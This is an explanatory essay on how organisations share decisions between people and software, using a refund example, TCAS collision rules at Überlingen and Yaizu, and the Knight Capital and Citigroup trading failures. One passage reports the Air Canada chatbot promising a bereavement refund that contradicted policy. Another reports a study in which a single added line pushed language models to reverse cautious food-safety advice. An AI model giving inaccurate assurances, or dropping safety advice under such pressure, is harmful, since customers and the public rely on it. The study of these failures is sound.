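# Who decides and who answers when people and machines share decisions in organisations

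## What it means to divide decisions between people and machines

Organisations have always divided decisions among their staff. A clerk may spend up to a certain sum, a manager signs for anything larger, and the board decides the biggest matters. Many organisations now also divide decisions between staff and machines, and they need rules for which decisions each makes, what happens when their answers differ, and who answers for the result. Here, "machine" means any software that produces a recommendation, a decision or an action, whether it follows fixed rules or runs an AI model.

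Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. Without software, a clerk reads the message, checks the courier's record, and pays or refuses. Software can take on more or less of this work. It can advise, by showing the clerk an estimate that the claim has a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, and leave the rest to the clerk. It can prepare the decision, by drafting a refusal letter that the clerk only has to send. Or it can execute the decision, by sending the refusal within seconds without any clerk seeing the claim. An AI agent, which takes a whole series of actions towards a goal, combines many such steps. The customer may get the same letter in each case, but someone in the shop has handed over a different part of the decision, often without noting which part.

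### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in a missing fact about the world, such as whether a parcel arrived. Judgement, in their narrow sense, means working out how much each outcome matters. Their example is a bank deciding whether to accept a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse it. When it is unsure, it also has to work out how much harm it would do by turning away an honest customer and how much by letting a thief through, which takes time and effort.

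The refund works the same way. Suppose a refund costs the shop $60 whether or not the claim is genuine, that refusing a false claim costs nothing, and that refusing a genuine one drives away a customer whose future orders would have earned the shop $200.

| | Claim is genuine | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the refund | −$60 | −$60 |
| Refuse | −$200 | $0 |

If p is the probability that the claim is genuine, refusing costs $200 × p on average, and paying costs $60. Refusing is therefore cheaper whenever p is below 30 per cent. At a score of 20 per cent, a refusal costs $40 on average, so the shop should refuse. The head of customer service then objects that honest customers who are refused also complain in public, and that the true loss is nearer $600. With that figure, the threshold drops to 10 per cent. A refusal at the same score of 20 per cent now costs $120 on average, so the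 shop should pay. Changing one figure in the table has reversed the decision, even though the prediction is the same.

So when a shop buys a better fraud score, whoever picks the $200 or the $600 still sets its refund policy. Where the software carries out the decision, that person may be a programmer who typed "0.3" into a settings file two years ago.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can judge, because no AI of the time could work out for itself what people value. They also concede that people can encode their judgement, since a programmer can write in the best action for a situation once someone knows it. From this they speculate about which work stays with people. Machines would handle common situations, because people worked out long ago what to do in them, and very rare ones, because nobody can predict them well enough to improve on a default. People would keep the situations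 in between, which a machine can recognise but whose outcomes nobody has yet weighed. The claim about rare situations is open to some doubt, because a default that does well on average can do very badly when the stakes are high.

The assumption that judgement stays with people has held up less well. A fraud score is only a number, but a language model can recommend an action and give reasons, and its recommendation already includes some weighing of outcomes. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tried to measure that weighing by having two versions of a small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rank five groups with a stake in a business decision. One was the raw model, and Meta had trained the other further to follow instructions and respect values such as safety. The raw version put shareholders first in 69 per cent of runs and customers first in 8 per cent. The further-trained version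 put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. A shop that adopts such a model therefore also adopts a view of how much customers matter that nobody in the shop chose.

### Authority on paper and in practice

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a given question in an organisation. A boundary is a stated limit on what a person or a machine may decide or do, and under what conditions, such as "the software may pay refunds of up to $100". The boundary is a hard limit if the payment system rejects any larger sum, no matter who enters it. It is a soft warning if the system only shows a message that the clerk can close before carrying on. The protocol is the agreed order of steps by which people and machines reach a decision, including what happens when they disagree. In the shop, the software might score the claim and the clerk then decide, but a clerk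 who wants to refuse a claim with a score above 50 per cent would pass it to a supervisor. Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge, as the clerk does here. An override means replacing the machine's decision with one's own, as when a clerk pays a claim that the software had refused.

The right to make a decision does not always bring control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and they model how a boss can have the first while her subordinate has the second. The boss employs the subordinate to look for projects. With probability E, she finds out for herself which project suits her best and picks it. With probability e, the subordinate finds out which one suits him best and proposes it. If the boss has found out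 nothing, she approves his proposal, because a blind pick of her own would probably turn out worse. The subordinate's choice therefore goes through with probability (1 − E) × e. When E is low, the boss has little control over which project is chosen, even though she has the right to overrule him every time.

If the refund software takes the subordinate's role, e is 1, because it has a proposal for every claim. A manager with 300 claims a day properly checks one in ten, so E is 0.1. The software's proposal then settles 90 per cent of refunds, though the manager signs every one. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that raise this share, including overload and urgency: the sooner a decision loses its value, the more likely the boss is to approve it without checking. They do not treat this as laziness. If the boss's favourite project is worth B to her, the subordinate's favourite is worth α × B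 to her, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their aims agree. She therefore loses almost nothing by approving without checking when α is near 1, but a good deal when it is low.

Their subordinate is a person with a career to look after, which makes the fit with software imperfect. A program has no private ambitions, so a low α must have another cause, such as a badly chosen target or the vendor's training. One of their two main arguments for delegating is that subordinates work harder at finding things out when they need not fear being overruled. That argument doesn't apply to software, but it still applies to the clerk, who has less reason to ring the courier if the software overrules her most days.

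Control over the list of options is harder to spot than control over the choice. Suppose the screen shows the manager only "pay in full" and "refuse". She chooses freely between them, but the option she would have wanted, "send a replacement", is missing. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still give final approval.

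Park also tested how easily a user can change a model's first recommendation, using 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and can either keep producing or halt. Park then added a line about shareholders, a crisis or competitors that favoured the less cautious option, and ran each combination of dilemma and line 50 times. Among dilemmas where a model had leaned towards caution, the added line reversed the majority recommendation of raw Llama in 20 of 30 combinations and of the further-trained Llama in 5 of 57. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini reversed in 15 of 60 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60. These are small models and a single line is weak pressure; a detailed company policy might have more effect. Few people would want a model to disregard food safety because a user mentioned the share price. But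 a manager who believes she is making the choice ought to know whether the model could have recommended anything else.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. It differs from approving a refusal unread, where the manager merely lacks information. A manager shows automation bias by approving a refusal because the score was low, despite having the courier's email admitting that the parcel is lost. More time per claim would help the manager who lacks information but might do nothing for the one with automation bias. In both cases, the manager's signature is poor evidence that a human decided, which becomes a legal problem wherever a statute requires a human decision.

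### Who answers for a refund

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a traveller could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the difference within a week of the first booking, but staff replied that the airline did not allow it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

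The chatbot's reply caused the loss in the sense that Moffatt would not have flown at that price without it. Responsibility for the task of keeping the chatbot's replies in line with the policy would lie with some employee or team, but the ruling does not name one. Liability, the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, fell on the airline. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate. He did not need to find out which employee had made the mistake. Aghion and Tirole report a similar argument in the older legal literature, that a principal should pay for damage when it has the power to intervene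 and the agent cannot pay. A chatbot cannot pay for damage. It also had no right to grant refunds, but its text still cost the airline money, apparently because nobody had effectively limited what it could promise.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a regulator or a court. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is different from liability. An employee can be accountable to a superior for the chatbot even though the airline alone owes the customer money. A program can supply a log for the forum to examine, but it can't lose a job or earn a bonus, so the actor has to be a person or an organisation. Buying the program from a vendor makes this more awkward because, as Park points out,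 managers still answer for recommendations whose limits the vendor has set.

Accountability involves rewards as much as punishments. Lindberg complains that scholars now use "sanction" to mean punishment alone, although the English word has a wider meaning. Suppose the refund software cuts the shop's refund bill by a third. Whoever takes credit for that should also have to explain where the saving came from, because refusing honest customers also cuts the bill, at least this year. A manager who collects the bonus but forwards the complaints to the software vendor accepts only the rewards of accountability.

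### Why settle it beforehand

Accountability comes mostly after the event, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. By then the money has already been lost. Suppose a courier's depot burns down overnight, and by breakfast 2,000 of a shop's customers have reported missing parcels. The shop's software, trained on data that linked sudden bursts of claims to fraud, refuses every claim within minutes. The staff may see the mistake at once and still spend the morning arguing about whether customer service, the fraud team or the technician who has the password may switch the software off. They could have avoided the argument by agreeing a rule in advance, such as "if refusals pass three times the daily average, the duty manager may suspend the software".

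That line works even though nobody foresaw a fire. Agrawal and colleagues quote Jean Tirole on the difference between what people could foresee and what they do foresee. Anyone can foresee that the oil price may rise, yet the parties to a contract still forget to tie their price to it. Thinking through every contingency takes more effort than it is worth. Nobody can list in advance what an employee should do in every circumstance, so employment contracts allocate decision rights instead, a point Agrawal and colleagues credit to the economist Herbert Simon. An organisation that uses software can likewise write down who decides when it cannot write down what to do.

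An organisation can also check decisions afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can stop or reverse the action later. Doing so has its own drawbacks, so she intervenes only when the loss is large enough to justify them. This is often sensible for refunds, since a shop that wrongly refuses a customer on Monday can pay on Tuesday. It is much less useful when the harm is complete before anyone checks.

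Fixed rules can also fit new situations badly. A $100 limit that made sense for an error-prone program may be too low for a later, more reliable version. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to labels such as "human in the loop" partly for this reason. Developers keep updating AI systems, so a category that suited one version may not suit the next, and the same system may be harmless in one use and need close oversight in another. Engin proposes placing each arrangement on separate scales for decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. The framework is conceptual, and Engin acknowledges that it has not been tested against real deployments over time.

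Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's authority as an adjustable weight. The final decision is α times the AI's recommendation plus (1 − α) times that of an older, validated procedure, and α moves between 0 and 1 as evidence about the AI comes in (this α is unrelated to Aghion and Tirole's). Dixon ran simulations comparing this policy with five simpler ones, including a constant weight and a confidence threshold. When the AI was poor throughout, a simple policy of shrinking back towards the old procedure did best. When the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, the adjustable policy did best. However, Dixon scored all six by the objective that the adjustable policy tries to maximise, which somewhat favours it. Weighting two recommendations also suits an investment portfolio better than a refund claim, which the shop usually either pays or refuses.

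Even the dial is a rule that people have to agree on beforehand, since someone must decide what counts as evidence and who may change the weight. The objection to fixed rules is a good reason to give every limit a review date and a named person who may change it, but it doesn't justify leaving staff without agreed rules on the morning of the depot fire.

The same questions apply to any such arrangement, whether in a cockpit or at a hiring desk. Who decides what? Where is the boundary, and does it hold when events move fast or unexpectedly? What happens when the person and the machine disagree? Who answers for the result, whether loss or gain?

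## Aircraft collision warnings: when the machine's order outranks the controller's

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where to fly, and pilots normally have to comply. The one standing exception is for instructions from TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System carried on airliners. When TCAS instructs pilots to climb or descend, they must do so even if a controller has just told them the opposite. This has been clear in the international rules only since November 2003. In the three years before that, two pairs of large jets had flown at each other because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller.

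### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers an incoming signal with the aircraft's altitude. The TCAS computer sends signals to the transponders around it, up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above and below. It uses the time each answer takes to arrive to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and the antenna to find its direction. Every second it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. TCAS does not depend on the controller's radar, so a fault on the ground cannot disable it, but it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

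TCAS warns pilots in two stages. At cruising height, the first warning comes about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. This traffic advisory is a voice in the cockpit saying "traffic, traffic". The pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready to act, but not change course on this warning alone. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". The usual instruction is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS can later raise this to 2,500.

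When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the standard procedure is for the pilot to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. The system's designers assume that he starts within five seconds. TCAS does not move the controls, and nothing in the aircraft stops a pilot from flying the other way. In 2002 the written rules did not clearly forbid this either.

### The collision over Überlingen

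On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance, in southern Germany. One was a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. The other was a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Germany had delegated control of this airspace to the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide, whose controllers worked in Zurich.

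*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), describes how one controller was handling all the traffic that night while his colleague rested. Technicians were changing the system, so the radar was running in a backup mode without its visual collision alarm, which would have gone off about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had made this clear to the controller. The main telephone lines were also off. He was guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen from a second screen as well, and he tried seven times to ring the airport on a faulty backup line. In Karlsruhe, German controllers saw the danger on their own alarm and tried eleven times to ring Zurich, without getting through.

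The controller had until 21:33:49 UTC to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend if the two aircraft were to stay properly separated. He gave the instruction exactly a minute later, 43 seconds before the collision.

| Seconds left | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic". The copilot is away from his seat | TCAS: "traffic, traffic". The crew has already spotted the Boeing | |
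| 43 | | The captain orders a descent before the controller has finished speaking | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | Finishes the instruction |
| 34 | The captain has switched off the autopilot and starts down | | |
| 33 | | The copilot points out that TCAS says climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
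| 29 | | The descent continues | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 19 | | The captain searches the sky to the right | Reports the Boeing on the right, though it is on the left |
| 13 | The crew radios that it is making a TCAS descent | | Is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot again points out that it says climb | |
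| 2 to 0 | The captain pushes the controls fully forward | The pilot pulls up hard | |

The aircraft hit each other at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

The Boeing's crew descended because of a TCAS instruction, and the Tupolev's crew descended because of the controller's. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. Specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its own.

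A height difference of about 50 feet determined which crew TCAS told to climb and which to descend. TCAS avoids making aircraft cross each other's height, so it told the Boeing, which was slightly lower, to descend. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, and the paper strip for that flight already showed a later descent to 35,000 feet. If the Tupolev had been lower, the controller and TCAS would both have told it to descend.

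The version of TCAS on board could reverse an advisory, but only if the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers had set strict conditions because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept reversing its advice. Both aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so the condition was never met. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and EUROCONTROL's simulation showed that TCAS would have reversed its advice with it. The Boeing's crew would still have had to obey the new instruction.

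The investigators could not tell why the Tupolev's captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, followed the controller. They thought he might have trusted controllers highly, doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from an instruction, or not known that the other aircraft normally gets the opposite advice. They assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The captain had already ordered a descent when TCAS announced "climb", and the controller's second call then cut short the discussion in the cockpit. The copilot was right both times, but he was sitting behind the pilots with no official role on this flight, and he didn't press the point.

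The crew had little TCAS experience to weigh against a controller's urgent instruction. They had passed a TCAS course, but without simulator practice, and their airline said they had never had a TCAS event in flight. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but their exercises, like most in the industry, did not include an advisory that contradicted a controller.

### What the rules said in 2002

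The BFU blamed the accident partly on the rules for TCAS. It found that the regulations published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, and the national rules and manuals based on them "were not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

The Tupolev's flight manual contradicted itself. One passage described looking out of the window and following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. If a controller ordered a descent while TCAS issued a climb advisory, the pilot could not comply with both passages. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that it applied only when no controller was available, although the guide also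 directed pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's instruction. ICAO's procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. ICAO warned against flying opposite to an advisory, but only in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications.

In 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already issued a leaflet saying that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. The leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to the group.

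One objection to an absolute rule is that the captain is responsible for the aircraft and may know something the computer doesn't. The investigators accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final say. But they thought he had no better basis for his decision than TCAS, at least with 36 seconds left and two aircraft closing at about 710 knots in the dark. They added that TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when other ways of keeping the aircraft apart have failed, so checking it with the controller defeats its purpose.

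Pilots have another reason to follow an advisory, which holds even if the machine's judgement is no better than theirs. An advisory to climb is safe partly because the other crew has been told to descend, just as driving on the right works because other drivers do the same. Going the opposite way is therefore much worse than ignoring the advisory. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it. German guidance already allowed pilots to decide against following an advisory in some circumstances, but stated that they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

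### The near-collision over Yaizu

A near-collision in Japan 17 months before Überlingen suggests that the problem was wider than a confusing Russian manual and a crew without simulator training. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), from EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, describes how a Boeing 747 and a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 with 677 people on board almost collided near the city of Yaizu on 31 January 2001. ACAS is ICAO's name for this type of collision warning system.

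The DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet when a controller cleared the 747 to climb through its level. The controller noticed the mistake when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

Visibility was excellent, and the 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would work. He also believed, as a reasonable person might, that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. But the investigators concluded that at that speed and height it is practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement by eye until it is very close. If the 747 had climbed as instructed, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft met, 800 feet above the level the DC-10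 had started from. Instead it passed about 130 feet beneath the DC-10, after one crew pulled up and the other pushed down at the last moment. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

These crews could see each other, but as at Überlingen, one followed the controller and the other followed the machine. The Japanese investigation also found that ICAO's provisions were not clear enough. Two cases are too few to show how often pilots chose the controller over the machine, but they show that good visibility and an experienced crew were not enough to prevent it.

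### The precedence rule and the gap in responsibility

Three months after Überlingen, the German investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and they must never manoeuvre against it. They may depart from it only if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft, and having the other aircraft in sight is not a sufficient reason.

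The Tupolev's manual gave priority over TCAS to the ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots that they are about to fly into terrain. If a pilot receives a TCAS order to descend during a ground proximity warning, the pilot should avoid the terrain.

A controller whose instruction no longer counts can hardly remain responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and ICAO had already addressed this before the accident. Under the procedures quoted by the BFU, the controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre as soon as it leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory. Once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the flight path but should pass on information about other traffic. The controller becomes responsible again when he acknowledges the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or earlier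 if he issues a new clearance while the aircraft is returning and the crew acknowledges it.

The controller and the crew both confirm when responsibility for separation returns to the controller. He loses it, however, as soon as the aircraft starts to follow TCAS, and he learns of this only when someone tells him. Over Überlingen, the Boeing began its TCAS descent about 34 seconds before the collision, and its crew reported it 13 seconds before. In between, the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. By the wording of the rule, he was no longer responsible for separating the two aircraft, yet he had every reason to believe that he was.

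The Boeing's crew could hardly have told the controller much sooner. The captain was flying alone until his copilot returned to his seat, and then the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. When the Boeing's crew finally got through, a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out their report. The rule meant to keep the controller quiet depended on that report, which his own transmissions had delayed.

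The obvious remedy is to send the advisory to the controller's screen automatically. TCAS equipment could already transmit this information in 2002, but nobody had activated the link to the ground. The BFU recommended such a link in 2004. With it, the controller would have known to stop issuing instructions, which is useful even if he still could not solve the conflict himself.

### Why there is no time to ask

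A pilot might reasonably want to check with the controller before disobeying him. The figures from Überlingen show what that would cost.

The resolution advisories came 36 seconds before the collision. Allow five seconds for the pilot to react and about three more to build up a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Because the aircraft is already gaining some height during those three seconds, they cost it only about 1.5 seconds' worth of climb. If the pilot first spends w seconds asking for advice, the height gained by the closest point is roughly

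25 × (36 − 5 − 1.5 − w) feet.

| What the pilot does first | Delay (w) | Height gained |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advisory at once | 0 seconds | about 740 feet |
| Asks the controller and waits for an answer | 16 seconds | about 340 feet |
| Waits until the controller's radar shows the Boeing descending | 28 seconds | about 40 feet |

The exchange would take 16 seconds if the frequency were free and the question and the answer each took about as long as the controller's first instruction, which lasted nearly eight seconds. Each second of delay loses 25 feet.

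Over Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew might have had enough vertical separation to survive a quick question to the controller, since the Boeing was descending out of the way. But a pilot can't count on that, because the other aircraft may have no TCAS, or its crew may hesitate too. More importantly, the controller couldn't have given a useful answer. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and showed the Boeing's descent only eight seconds before the collision. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet when it had already dropped to about 35,600. If they had asked which way to go, he would almost certainly have repeated his instruction to descend.

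The controller was paying attention when he gave his instruction, unlike the manager who approves refunds unread, but the information he needed arrived too late. In such a situation, whether the crew should obey the controller or the machine has to be decided before the flight, because the crew cannot discuss who is right once the warning sounds. The crew can still refuse an advisory that would plainly endanger the aircraft.

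### Getting pilots to comply

A rule that gives the machine precedence does not ensure that pilots obey it. In January 2022, more than 18 years after ICAO's change, the ACAS II Bulletin still used the Yaizu case to remind pilots to follow advisories promptly, even when they believe they can see the other aircraft. Its publishers evidently thought some pilots might still not comply.

Training helps, particularly if it includes conflicts between TCAS and the controller. Pilots who have only heard a lecture about TCAS have to overcome, in five seconds and under stress, a habit of obeying controllers that they have practised on every flight. The investigators recommended simulator training for this reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration had also tried to settle who answers when a crew does not respond to an advisory. Its 2001 guidance said that the crew effectively takes responsibility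 for the safety of the flight. That is a sensible rule for overrides in general, but it does not protect the passengers of the other aircraft.

Another approach is an autopilot function, developed by Airbus, that flies the resolution advisory while the crew monitors it. This removes most of the reaction delay and means that the aircraft follows the advisory by default if the pilot hesitates, which it would not do under the older arrangement. Pilots can still override the advisory by disconnecting the autopilot. The automatic manoeuvre depends on accurate altitude data, and the function alone would not have helped the Boeing over Überlingen, whose crew followed their advisory anyway.

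### Where the machine is silent

Near the ground, TCAS gives up its authority by design. An order to descend could fly an aircraft into the ground, so the computer checks its height with a radio altimeter and withholds instructions below certain limits. The Tupolev's manual listed them:

| Height above the ground | What TCAS leaves out |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Instructions to increase a descent |
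| Below 900 feet when descending, or 1,100 feet when climbing | All resolution advisories |
| Below 400 feet when descending, or 600 feet when climbing | Spoken messages |

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter at roughly 300 feet, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew had received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds earlier. At that height TCAS could not follow it with an instruction to climb, so the crew had only a warning to look for other aircraft. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots should not manoeuvre in response to that warning alone.

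Lowering the limits would bring other dangers, because aircraft near an airport routinely fly close together and a sudden climb or descent there can create a new conflict. But the limits mean that the order of precedence changes during an approach. Below about 900 feet, avoiding a collision again depends on the controller, the planned routes and what the pilots can see. Anyone assessing a crowded airport therefore cannot count TCAS as a last line of defence for the final part of the descent.

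### Who answered for Überlingen

The German investigators named causes, but by law their report was not meant to assign blame or liability. They identified two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction. The underlying causes they named were contradictory rules and two failures by the air traffic company's management, which had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night and had tolerated controllers working alone for years.

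The controller had agreed to let his colleague rest. He had not read the notices about the technical work, but they would have helped little because they did not specify which safety functions he would lose. A technical expert and a second system manager were in the room and might have helped, but nobody had told him why they were there. The company's rules required someone to warn neighbouring control centres that the telephones were off, but did not assign the task to anyone. The investigators concluded that he could not safely do all the work he had taken on.

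In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, Johnson (2004) wrote that the investigation should have examined the preparations for the upgrade more closely. He noted that the report offered little guidance on assessing the risks of such work beforehand, even though it deprived controllers of support they needed. The company's safety department could have assessed those risks, but nobody had told it about the work. Johnson also found that the company had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-misses with similar features. On this view, much of the responsibility lay with people who were not in the control room that night.

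A Swiss court ruled similarly in September 2007, convicting four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitting four others. Three of the four convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. The controller was not among the defendants. A man whose wife and two children died on the Tupolev had killed him in February 2004.

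## Automated trading: limits fixed before the machine acts

In much of today's share trading, software carries out its own decisions, whereas a pilot who receives a TCAS instruction still has to fly the manoeuvre. A person decides what to buy or sell, and software splits the order into small pieces, chooses when and where to send each one, and sends it. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital completed more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, which was too fast for employees to approve each one. A firm that trades this way has to set the software's limits beforehand and decide whether reaching a limit stops the software or only warns somebody.

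### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described what happened. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

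The router still contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace the old Power Peg code and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the setting still switched on Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation.

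The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, employees generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth processed 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for each, although another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer orders as complete. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

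By the time Knight stopped the router, it had traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm relied on people watching a screen that displayed the positions but not the limits, so they had to remember the limits. In heavy trading the screen also lagged and showed wrong figures. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account collected shares from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

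Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, which took effect when losses or gains passed a limit. The previous October, one of its desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders, and the SEC criticised it for reacting so narrowly.

### What a limit would have saved

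A firm can estimate its exposure to a faulty trading program as

loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open, so Knight spent most of that time stopping the program. At that rate, if Knight had disconnected the router within five minutes, it would have lost about $51 million. If someone had read the first email, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to repair the server before the market opened, and might have lost nothing.

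The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, they naturally looked for the cause, while the firm lost as much money each minute as it would in a serious trading accident.

An automatic limit doesn't need to know the cause. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in total, so they grew by about $148 million a minute, and Knight lost about seven cents on each dollar of them. At those average rates, a hard limit on the total position would have had these effects:

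| Trading stops when the position reaches | Time after the open | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | under 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No automatic stop | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The first row uses the limit Knight had chosen for the account. A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher, because a $2 million limit would have halted the firm's normal business within moments. But even a $1 billion limit would have saved about $390 million.

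These estimates are rough because Knight's losses did not build up at a perfectly steady rate, and because a program can overshoot its limit if it has unfilled orders at the exchange. The SEC found that Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not include such orders. Counting each order against the limit before it leaves the firm avoids the problem.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had several hard limits in place when a trader there entered an order more than 7,000 times too large. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated.

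According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's deal. The order screen had separate fields for the value in dollars and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

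The trader then checked the total. A data feed was down, so the software had no price for the index and used −1 instead. It multiplied this by 58 million and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one.

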